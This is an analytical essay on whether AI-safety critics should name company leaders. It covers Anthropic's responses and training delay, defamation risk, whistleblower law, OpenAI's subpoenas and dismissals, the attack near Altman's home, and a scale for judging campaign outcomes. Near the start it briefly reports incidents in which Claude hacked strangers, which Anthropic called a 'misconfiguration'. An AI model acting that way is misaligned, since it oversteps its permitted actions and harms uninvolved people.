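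The last three were about what Anthropic had told the public and politicians. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic had written that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as a "misconfiguration". After the White House accord, it had said that "you can't do safety from second place". And its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

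Amodei called the first four ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. He defended the changes to the safety rules, saying the company needed flexibility. He agreed that the company could have handled the last three better, and took responsibility for them.

He then listed nine decisions of his own that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. For instance, the company had its powerful Mythos models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

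Calvin's list was well suited to getting an answer because each item was specific enough for Amodei to admit, deny or defend, and he did some of each. But his admissions were only verbal, and Anthropic had walked back the letter to Congress before Calvin brought it up.

In his next essay, at the end of November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. That is much closer to what Calvin wanted than the leaked draft bill was. But many other people had also attacked the draft, so Calvin's criticism may not explain the change. Amodei's position is also only a statement, and it includes an exception. Outsiders will be able to check the statement against the next bill that Anthropic supports.

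### The MisAnthropic Statement

Four weeks after Amodei's reply, critics dropped the itemised approach. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say they single out Anthropic, although its rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain.

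The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), targeted Anthropic's "safety" branding. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) summarised the organisers' three main charges: that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage; that it weakened its safety policy in February; and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

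The second charge is easy to confirm because Anthropic published both versions of the policy. Amodei had already disputed something close to the third charge in his reply to Calvin, saying Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Both accounts could be true of different bills, so a critic making the third charge should name the bill and say what Anthropic asked legislators to change.

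The odd mixture of signatories includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and several leaders of the PauseAI groups. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

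A statement that both pausers and accelerationists can sign is hard to dismiss as the work of one faction, but it can't include many demands. Verdon and the head of PauseAI presumably want Anthropic to do opposite things, and the text makes no specific demands of the company. It tells readers to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but doesn't explain how they would do that or what the company could do to satisfy them.

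Some signatories also have interests readers should know about. Hendrycks has advised xAI, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Most of the others have no obvious commercial stake, and the page lists everyone's affiliation beside their name.

There is a reasonable case against the statement's central claim, and Mowshowitz made most of it three weeks before the statement appeared. He thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough, and that Anthropic's safety culture is relatively strong but probably inadequate. Calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" is compatible with that view, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that Anthropic is worse than its rivals, which the signatories did not try to prove.

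The text names no individual, although two of its signatories, Tyler Johnston and Meetali Jain, belong to groups that had criticised Altman by name. The next day another signatory, Nate Soares, who runs a research institute on AI risk, published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). In it he accused Amodei personally of dodging a television interviewer's question about whether AI could kill everyone. Anything Anthropic did after 19 November therefore followed both criticism that named only the company and criticism that named Amodei.

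At the share listing that day, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). This was the image the signatories objected to, but he would probably have said the same if nobody had published a statement. Investors were not deterred either, and the share sale raised a record $81.3 billion.

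The statement could still hurt Anthropic through recruitment. Amodei describes how this works in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a reputation for safety is very valuable to Anthropic, and researchers who stopped believing in it would work elsewhere. So far, the main evidence for this mechanism is Amodei's own account.

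### Anthropic's pause

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down, and news reports differed on what it had paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of advanced models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described both, as separate measures.

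The difference affects what outsiders can check. They can see whether Anthropic releases a model, but it had released one that same month, so for a while a pause will look like the normal gap between releases. They can't see when a training run starts, though the METR staff working inside Anthropic might be able to confirm the delay.

Amodei said Anthropic would use the extra time, at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied by January.

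Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that build and run its models, to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). These moves may matter more than the delay because they are supposed to last indefinitely.

#### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay puts off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

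The two claims are compatible. Amodei was describing how much of its position in the race Anthropic might give up, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's researchers will keep working during the delay, so most progress continues without the new model. Lifland's figure comes from a very uncertain model of AI progress, but the basic point doesn't depend on the exact number of days.

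Lifland thinks more highly of another measure. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. He estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay full automation by about two months.

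The waiting period is also the measure that comes closest to addressing the signatories' main complaint, that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it. It lasts two weeks, which is a small concession to people who wanted the company to stop racing, and Anthropic calls it an experiment.

#### Why Anthropic did it

Amodei announced the delay twelve days after the MisAnthropic Statement, but that timing alone doesn't show that the signatories caused it. Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September, and some of the staff moves had happened in "recent months", so they began before the statement. If Anthropic had already decided to postpone the training run by 18 November, the statement cannot have been the reason.

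Anthropic was also under pressure from Coxon's resignation, METR's November report on how much the company's development had sped up, and the protest on the day of the listing. Congress was about to change hands, and calls for new restrictions were growing. Nolan also reported rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted.

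Anthropic had also just raised its money, so it could better afford a delay than a month earlier. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Anthropic couldn't have counted on that, and investors may have been reacting to something else, but the rise weakens the usual assumption that shareholders punish a company for slowing down.

The statement may still have had an effect. Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, so looking careless would hurt it more than publishing a thousand words from Amodei on safety. The signatories may have made him keener to announce the delay, or to add the waiting period. Only people at Anthropic could settle this, by saying what the company had planned before 18 November.

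### What critics got without naming anyone

Criticism that names only the company has worked most clearly when documents were missing. Google and xAI both published safety reports within about six weeks of complaints that they were missing, and critics didn't have to blame Hassabis or Musk. A report is a small burden on the company, and critics can show that it is missing. Naming a leader first would waste that tactic on a demand like this. It would also make the leader's influence impossible to judge, because the company might have given way without it.

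The costlier changes are harder to credit to either naming leaders or naming only the company. OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic delayed one while critics were attacking both the companies and their chief executives, and each company said it had acted for its own safety reasons.

Calvin's exchange with Amodei weakens one argument for naming executives, that criticism of a company never reaches anyone who feels responsible. Amodei answered for Anthropic's conduct himself and admitted several mistakes. But he may be unusual, since he co-founded the company and often defends its strategy in public. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law, a spokesperson replied, so a critic who wants Altman's own explanation may still have to ask him by name.

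## Legal and physical risks of naming a person

A critic takes little legal risk by publicly asking Sam Altman who approved a release. Accusing him of lying about it is riskier, because he could sue for defamation. Companies can also retaliate against critics in other ways, especially their own employees. The person named faces physical risks as well. In April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home.

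### Defamation in the United States

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. American law makes it hard for public figures to win a defamation case. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later Supreme Court decisions, they have to prove that the speaker acted with "actual malice". This means that the speaker, whether spiteful or not, knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The proof must be "clear and convincing", which is a higher standard than in most civil cases.

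Recklessness here requires more than carelessness, because the speaker must have seriously doubted the statement and published it anyway. A campaigner would probably be safe after honestly misreading a safety framework, but might not be after deliberately ignoring a document that contradicted the accusation. A campaign's own emails can decide the case, and a leader's lawyer would hope to find a message such as "We can't really show he saw this."

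Altman, Amodei and Musk would almost certainly count as public figures, but the little-known head of a product team might not. In many states a private person can win a defamation suit without proving that the speaker was more than negligent. A campaign may therefore take a bigger legal risk by naming the team's head than by naming the chief executive, even if the team's head had more to do with the lapse.

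Opinions have strong protection, but the words "in my opinion" don't protect a statement by themselves. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a false fact. For example, "In my opinion, she lied to the board" implies that the speaker knows of a lie. An opinion is much safer when the critic sets out the true facts behind it and lets readers judge.

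Adding "allegedly" gives little legal protection, since someone who repeats an accusation can generally be liable for it too. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, a campaigner said that Altman was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026). Altman would be very unlikely to sue over that remark, but OpenAI's public statements did not identify who made the decision. "OpenAI fired three safety researchers" makes much the same point without guessing who was responsible.

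Companies can sue for defamation too, so leaving out the leader's name doesn't remove the risk. In California, defendants sued over speech on a public issue can ask a judge to dismiss a weak lawsuit early, and recover their legal fees if they win. They still need a lawyer in the meantime, which is a serious problem for a group with one employee, such as the Midas Project.

### How England differs

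English law is harder on the critic. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the person suing has to show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. They don't have to prove that it was false or that the critic acted with malice. The critic must then establish a defence, such as that the statement was substantially true, that it was an honest opinion with a stated basis in fact, or that the critic reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest.

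Suppose a campaigner publishes an anonymous insider's claim that an executive threw away a safety warning, and the executive sues for defamation. In the United States, a well-known executive would have to prove that the claim was false and that the campaigner knew this or seriously doubted the claim. In England, the campaigner would have to prove that the claim was true, which is difficult if the insider won't testify, or show that publishing it was reasonable. To decide whether it was reasonable, a court would consider how the campaigner checked the claim and whether the executive had a chance to reply.

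The choice of target also matters more in England, where a business has to show that the statement caused serious financial loss, or is likely to, while an individual only has to show serious harm to their reputation. The same accusation is therefore somewhat safer to make against Google DeepMind than against Hassabis.

American critics have some protection from English lawsuits. English courts usually hear a case against someone who lives abroad only if England is clearly the most appropriate place for it, and American courts won't enforce a foreign judgment that doesn't meet American standards for protecting speech. PauseAI's British branch can't rely on either rule.

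### One accusation written three ways

In an invented case, testers at an AI company called Tallow write on 3 March that the company should delay its new model because the safeguards against questions about weapons don't work. Tallow releases the model on 10 March. The company's safety framework gives the final decision to the chief executive, Janet Pruitt. Nobody outside the company knows whether she read the testers' report.

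An angry campaigner might write:

> Janet Pruitt knew her model would help terrorists, and she lied about it to get rich.

This is very risky because it makes claims about what Pruitt knew, what she said and why she did it, and the campaigner has no evidence for any of them. It also says terrorists would certainly benefit, when the testers only had doubts about the safeguards.

A more careful campaigner might write:

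> In my opinion, Janet Pruitt ignored her own testers' warning.

This version drops the terrorists, the lie and the motive, but it still implies that Pruitt received the warning. If the head of product had kept the warning from her, the statement would be false. The campaigner could probably still defend it in an American lawsuit if they honestly believed it, but defending it in England would be harder.

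A defensible version sticks to the record:

> Tallow's testers recommended a delay on 3 March, and the company released the model a week later. Its framework gives Janet Pruitt the final decision. We asked her whether she had read the recommendation, and she did not answer. We think she should publish it and explain why Tallow went ahead.

A reader may still suspect Pruitt, but the campaigner has admitted that the main fact is unknown. This matters because a court can find that a selection of true facts implies something false. The wording is less exciting than the other two versions, but it ends with a demand Pruitt could meet, and she couldn't dismiss the statement by pointing out an error.

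### Confidential documents and whistleblowers

Even the defensible version could put someone in legal trouble if a Tallow employee leaked the testers' report. Truth is a defence to defamation, but not to a claim that an employee broke a confidentiality agreement or revealed a trade secret.

Confidentiality duties mainly bind the person who accepted them. In the United States, an outsider who lawfully receives a document can usually publish it if it concerns a matter of public importance, even if the source had no right to share it. The outsider faces more legal risk if they helped take the document or persuaded an employee to break a contract. In England, someone who knows a document is confidential may have a duty not to disclose it, unless disclosure is in the public interest.

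California's SB 53 bars AI companies from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. They are protected if they report this to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem.

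The law also helps employees prove their case. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

The law does not protect employees who tell journalists, campaigners or outside evaluators, and it does not cover everyone who might know something. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at Anthropic, so he might not have qualified for protection even if he had gone to the Attorney General. Other laws provide some further protection. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government, and federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer for the same purpose.

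An insider with evidence against a named leader should speak to a lawyer before speaking to a campaigner, and a campaigner who cares about the source should suggest this.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used its legal dispute with Elon Musk to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofit groups that had opposed its restructuring or raised questions about it, including the Midas Project, Encode, Ekō and Tyler Whitmer's legal group. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence, and a company in a lawsuit can send one to people who are not part of the case.

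Nathan Calvin, then Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with subpoenas for him and for Encode. The one for him covered his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a bill Encode was supporting. Tyler Johnston said OpenAI had asked his group, the Midas Project, for its communications about the restructuring with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI staff, and that insurers had since refused to cover the group.

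OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the lawsuit. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode said it received no funding from Musk.

OpenAI's explanation is partly convincing. Musk ran a rival company and was trying to reverse the restructuring, and the New Yorker's reporters later traced damaging material about Altman to Musk's intermediaries. A request for evidence of payments from Musk would have been reasonable. But messages about a state safety bill had little to do with who was paying for a lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticized the subpoenas and acknowledged that he might be risking his career.

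Whatever OpenAI intended, a small group that receives a subpoena has to spend time and money on it, even if the group refuses to hand over anything. The subpoena can also scare off sources, who may worry that the company will read their messages. A campaign should decide early what it needs to write down and keep. Once it receives or expects a subpoena, deleting relevant messages can be a serious offence.

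### The dismissals of safety researchers

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

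The researchers gave their side in a letter they posted to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed Korbak over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had given him no further details.

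Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Balesni it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang, by contrast, said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error at OpenAI, and had reported it within minutes.

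Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Huo (2026) reported the same disagreement in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a rule on handling information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more readily against people it finds troublesome. To judge the dispute, outsiders would need to see the rule, the messages and how OpenAI treated other staff who did something similar. OpenAI has not published that evidence, perhaps for good reasons such as privacy or the prospect of a lawsuit, so the public has little basis for accepting its account over the researchers'.

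SB 53 would probably have protected Korbak or Balesni if they had warned the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't protect a disclosure to METR in the same way. A company that invites evaluators in should tell its employees in writing what they may share.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman a few months earlier. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback.

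Some AI critics also allege that anonymous accounts have attacked them online. AI companies and their leaders have many unpaid supporters, so a hostile account is not evidence of retaliation by a company. To blame a company, a critic would need evidence tying it to the account, such as a payment record or testimony from someone who ran the account.

### Whether critics who named leaders fared worse

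There is no clear sign that naming a leader made retaliation more likely. The Midas Project had published a dossier on Altman's integrity before it was subpoenaed, but Encode and Whitmer's group had mainly made arguments about OpenAI's structure, and they received subpoenas too. All three groups had got involved in a restructuring worth many billions of dollars to OpenAI.

The researchers dismissed in 2026 are not known to have publicly attacked Altman beforehand, and their dispute with OpenAI was about information. Todor Markov called Altman a liar in a court filing and apparently kept his OpenAI shares. He was already working at Anthropic, so OpenAI could not fire him.

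Musk's companies have also taken legal action against critics of the company itself. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research on hateful posts on the site. X accused the group of breaking its terms of service and improperly obtaining data, but did not claim defamation. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech.

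The best evidence on the other side is that most of OpenAI's directors lost their seats after dismissing Altman. But firing him was a much bigger threat to him than an open letter would be.

These cases are too few and too different to rule out a modest extra risk from naming a person. They do suggest that the risk depends more on the critic's position than on whether the critic names someone. Employees with access to confidential information can lose their jobs over a disagreement that never mentions the chief executive, and small groups can face legal bills for hindering a deal.

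### The attacks near Altman's home

The fullest account of the firebombing is *Criminal Complaint*, by an FBI agent, Villalobos (2026). According to the complaint, Daniel Moreno-Gama, who had travelled from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. Less than an hour and a half later, he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene. Nobody was hurt.

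Moreno-Gama, who was 20, faces state and federal charges. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that the state charges include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry sentences from 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal term that includes firebombs, and with damaging property using explosives.

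The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. His lawyers say he was suffering from acute psychosis and call the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). On 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his diagnosis could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers were not seeking this for now.

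Two days after the firebombing, someone in a passing car apparently fired a gun near Altman's home. The evidence that this was an attack on him is much weaker than for the firebombing, though many people remember it as a second attack. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) attributed the claim in its headline to the police. The San Francisco Police Department's press release, *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026), refers to "possible shots fired" and a car that drove past a residence, but does not identify Altman.

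Officers arrested two people and seized three guns. The charge was negligent discharge, which covers firing a gun dangerously rather than trying to hit someone. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was the target. Altman's critics and supporters should stop calling it a political attack unless new evidence emerges.

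#### Whether an article caused the firebombing

Hours after the firebombing, Altman mentioned an "incendiary article" about him in a blog post and added that "words have power". The New Yorker had published its investigation of him days before. An editor at Transformer, an AI newsletter, objected that Altman was implying that critical journalism had caused the attack. Altman then said he regretted some of his wording, according to Wong's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*.

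The editor was right to object. The article came before the attack, but that doesn't show that Moreno-Gama had read it, let alone that it made him act. The complaint describes a document he was carrying, in which he wrote about AI causing human extinction, whereas the article was mostly about whether Altman tells the truth. Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier, so his interest in the subject was not new. His lawyer said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, Courthouse News reported.

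The complaint doesn't mention the article, but Villalobos included only what was needed to justify an arrest, so the omission proves little. Better evidence may emerge at trial, such as a message in which Moreno-Gama discussed the article, or proof that he planned the trip before it came out.

AI safety groups are in a more awkward position than the New Yorker because the document repeated their central warning. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had posted about 34 messages on its forum. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

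Millions of people have heard that AI might cause human extinction, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. It would be unreasonable to ask people who believe it to keep quiet. But telling the public that one named man is about to kill everybody is more dangerous than saying that his company's safeguards are inadequate, because an unstable reader could take it as a reason to stop him by force. Campaigners can make their case without that claim.

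Naming Altman may not have added much to the danger in this case. He was already one of the most famous executives in the world, and Moreno-Gama's document listed leaders, directors and investors from several companies. A campaign that makes an obscure manager famous could increase that person's risk far more, and the manager is unlikely to have security guards, as Altman does.

### Working limits for a campaign

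Campaigners should criticize what a leader did at work and leave the rest of the leader's life alone. Altman's decisions about releases, contracts and staff are fair subjects, and so is a financial interest that might affect those decisions. OpenAI described Greg Brockman's political donations as a private matter, but they were also an attempt to influence the law, which made them fair to criticize. Rumours about a leader's sex life or health usually have nothing to do with a safety lapse.

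A campaign should never publish an executive's home address, daily movements or details about their children or partner, even if the information is already public. It should also check photographs, court papers and linked documents for addresses before posting them. The document police found on Moreno-Gama listed executives' names and addresses. Critics who want to protest in person can go to the company's offices.

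American law permits a lot of violent rhetoric as long as it isn't a genuine threat or likely to cause immediate lawbreaking. Campaigners should set themselves a stricter limit. Different readers could take "Stop Altman before it's too late" as a call for a vote, a lawsuit or a firebombing. "Ask the Attorney General to investigate this release" is much harder to misread. Groups with open forums also need someone who reads ambiguous messages promptly and knows when to call the police.

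Before publishing, the critic should send the accusation and the evidence to the person named, with a reasonable deadline for a reply. That person may know of a document that changes the story. Asking also supports the public-interest defence in England and makes it harder to argue that the critic avoided the truth. But a company with advance warning can send lawyers' letters or publish its own version first. A critic who fears that the company will destroy evidence can save copies before asking. The critic should publish the substance of any reply beside the accusation.

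Campaigns will still make mistakes, and critics who have asked companies to admit their failures should admit their own. The correction belongs at the top of the original page, with the date, the old claim and the accurate one. Quietly editing the text leaves the false version in screenshots and other people's articles. If a campaign wrote that an executive "knew" about a warning and later learns that the report never reached her, it should send the correction to everyone who received the accusation, including journalists and officials.

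## Testing whether naming caused the change

A campaign that has taken the risk of naming a leader should find out whether it achieved anything. It should first record what the company did, and only then ask why. Process tracing is the close study of a single case for evidence that favours one explanation over another. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) argues that this method fails if the researcher has not first described each step properly.

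Campaigners are tempted to skip describing exactly what the company changed. They remember that it backed down but forget that it did so only in some countries or only for former staff.

### How far the response went

A five-level scale is enough for most campaigns:

- 0: no public response
- 1: a verbal response, such as an apology, explanation or promise
- 2: a change to a written rule, such as a contract, policy or safety framework
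- 3: a change in conduct that outsiders have checked
- 4: a change that is still in force a year later

A campaign's level is the highest one reached by any change that addresses the critics' complaint. Written rules rank below conduct because a company can publish a rule and then ignore it, as the Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing with Astra's risk tiers. Companies can also skip a level, as X did when it restricted Grok's image tool although Musk never apologised.

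The top level exists because victories can be short-lived. *The Impact of Protest Movements on the Establishment* (Giugni and Bosi, 2012) cites the French student protests of May 1968, which led to a law reforming higher education that July. By September, revisions had eroded it. Altman's dismissal in 2023 lasted less than a week. If a campaign demands a single act, such as publishing a safety report, level 4 would mean that the company was still publishing such reports for its new models a year later.

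The scale measures how solid a change is, not how much it matters. A minor correction to a contract can score 4, while a long delay to a dangerous model might score only 3.

### Four tests of cause

Giugni and Bosi call causal attribution the most fundamental problem in research on what protest movements achieve. It is hard to know whether a change would have happened without the movement. It helps to ask whether the change followed the naming, whether it matched the demand, whether the person named made it, and whether a rival explanation accounts for it just as well.

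Some answers are stronger evidence than others. In Collier's terms, an explanation must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. Finding a "smoking gun" confirms an explanation, while not finding one only weakens it somewhat. A "straw in the wind" makes an explanation slightly more or less likely but neither confirms it nor rules it out. A "doubly decisive" test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the others, but such evidence is rarely available in practice, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods.

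#### Timing

Timing is a hoop test, meaning it can rule out a campaign as the cause of a change but can't prove that it was. When the "Right to Warn" letter came out in June 2024, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff. OpenAI says the hotline opened in April, so the letter couldn't have prompted it.

The relevant date is when the company made its decision, which may be well before the announcement. The naming may also start before publication, because a reporter who asks a company about documents with the chief executive's signature on them is already putting pressure on that person. With OpenAI's exit agreements, a reader who looked only at publication dates could get the order of the naming and the decision wrong.

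#### The match with the demand

A change that closely matches an unusual demand is better evidence of a campaign's effect than a change that many people wanted. If critics ask for a list of every account reported to the police in each country and the company publishes one, coincidence is unlikely. A committee formed after critics ask for "more safety" is weaker evidence, because the company could have had many other reasons to form it.

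Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. His departure is weak evidence that "Right to Warn" had an effect, because the signatories had asked for protection for staff who raise concerns, which has little to do with Altman's seat on a committee.

A poor match between the demand and what the company did doesn't rule out the campaign as a cause. Giugni and Bosi point out that movements' greatest effects are often ones they never asked for. They also note that movements change their goals over time. A campaigner should therefore write the demand down at the start, because otherwise it is easy to reinterpret it later to fit what the company did.

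#### The person who acted

Naming a leader is supposed to work by making that person act. If the board, a regulator or a court imposed the change, the campaign may still have helped, but not in that way. The test is therefore whether the named leader made the change. This is quite easy to check for Greg Brockman, since only he and his wife could withhold their money, but much harder for a change in company policy. OpenAI's letters releasing former staff came from the company, and outsiders don't know whether Altman ordered them, agreed to them reluctantly or merely heard about them.

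Passing this test shows only that the leader controlled the outcome. The leader may have acted for reasons unrelated to the critics.

#### Rival explanations

The last test usually does the most to weaken the claim that naming caused the change. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* (Suh, 2012) describes how researchers tested the common belief that women's movements had increased US legislators' support for women's issues between 1956 and 1979. They found that the connection was spurious, because the rise in women's paid employment had both helped the movements and improved women's status.

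The same thing can easily happen with AI companies. The Hugging Face hack gave people a reason to criticise Altman and also gave OpenAI a reason to be more careful. Criticism and caution would have risen together even if nobody at OpenAI had read the criticism.

In a note added to his article in 2019, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can overlap or work together. A regulator's threat might make a company willing to change, and a named executive's embarrassment might determine when it does. In that case, the critic should claim only that naming affected the timing.

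The possibility that criticism of the company alone caused the change needs checking every time. An email from a company's lawyer would be strong evidence against this explanation if it said, for example, "We turned this down in March, but she wants it gone before the article about her runs." Outsiders seldom see such a message unless a lawsuit or a leak reveals it.

### Thirteen episodes compared

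The table applies the scale to thirteen episodes from 2024 to 2026. The last column gives the confidence that the criticism helped produce the result, which is a judgment, not a calculation. A dash means there is no clear result to explain.

| Episode | Target | Demand | Other pressures | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of exit agreements, May 2024 | OpenAI, then Altman and other executives | Stop using shares to silence former staff (implied) | Angry staff | 4 | Medium |
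| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | AI companies | Accept four principles protecting critics | Members of Congress, complaint to a federal regulator | 2 | Low |
| Missing Gemini 2.5 Pro report, April 2025 | Google | Publish the safety report | Google's own promises | 3 | Medium |
| Not For Private Gain, April 2025 | OpenAI | Halt the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control | Two attorneys general, Musk's lawsuit, other nonprofits | 4 | Medium |
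| The OpenAI Files, June 2025 | Altman and OpenAI | Keep the profit cap, strengthen oversight, vet leaders | Two attorneys general, other campaigns | 0 | – |
| Grok 4's missing report, July 2025 | xAI | Publish the safety tests | European Union rules | 3 | Low |
| Parliamentarians' letter, August 2025 | Google DeepMind, through Hassabis | Set a timetable for safety reports | None with legal force | 1 at most | – |
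| Hunger strike in London, September 2025 | Hassabis | Promise to stop if all rivals do | An interviewer's direct question | 1 | Low |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Mostly X and xAI | Stop the images | Regulators in Britain, California and the EU | 3 | High for the regulators, low for criticism of Musk |
| Tumbler Ridge, February to April 2026 | Altman | Apologise publicly | Public anger over eight deaths | 1 | High |
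| Super PAC donations, 2026 | Brockman and OpenAI | Stop funding the group | Staff, a boycott, a planned share sale | 3 | Medium |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Rethink the race, perhaps ban further advances | The Hugging Face hack, faster progress in AI | 1 | High |
| The MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Anthropic | Nothing specific | Coxon, protesters, a new Congress | Too early | – |

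Several of these scores are open to dispute.

#### The exit agreements

The score of 4 covers only the contracts, and there is no sign that OpenAI has brought the old terms back. A critic who thinks the main issue was whether people could safely speak up would give a lower score. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, credited the company for the change but said employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", as quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

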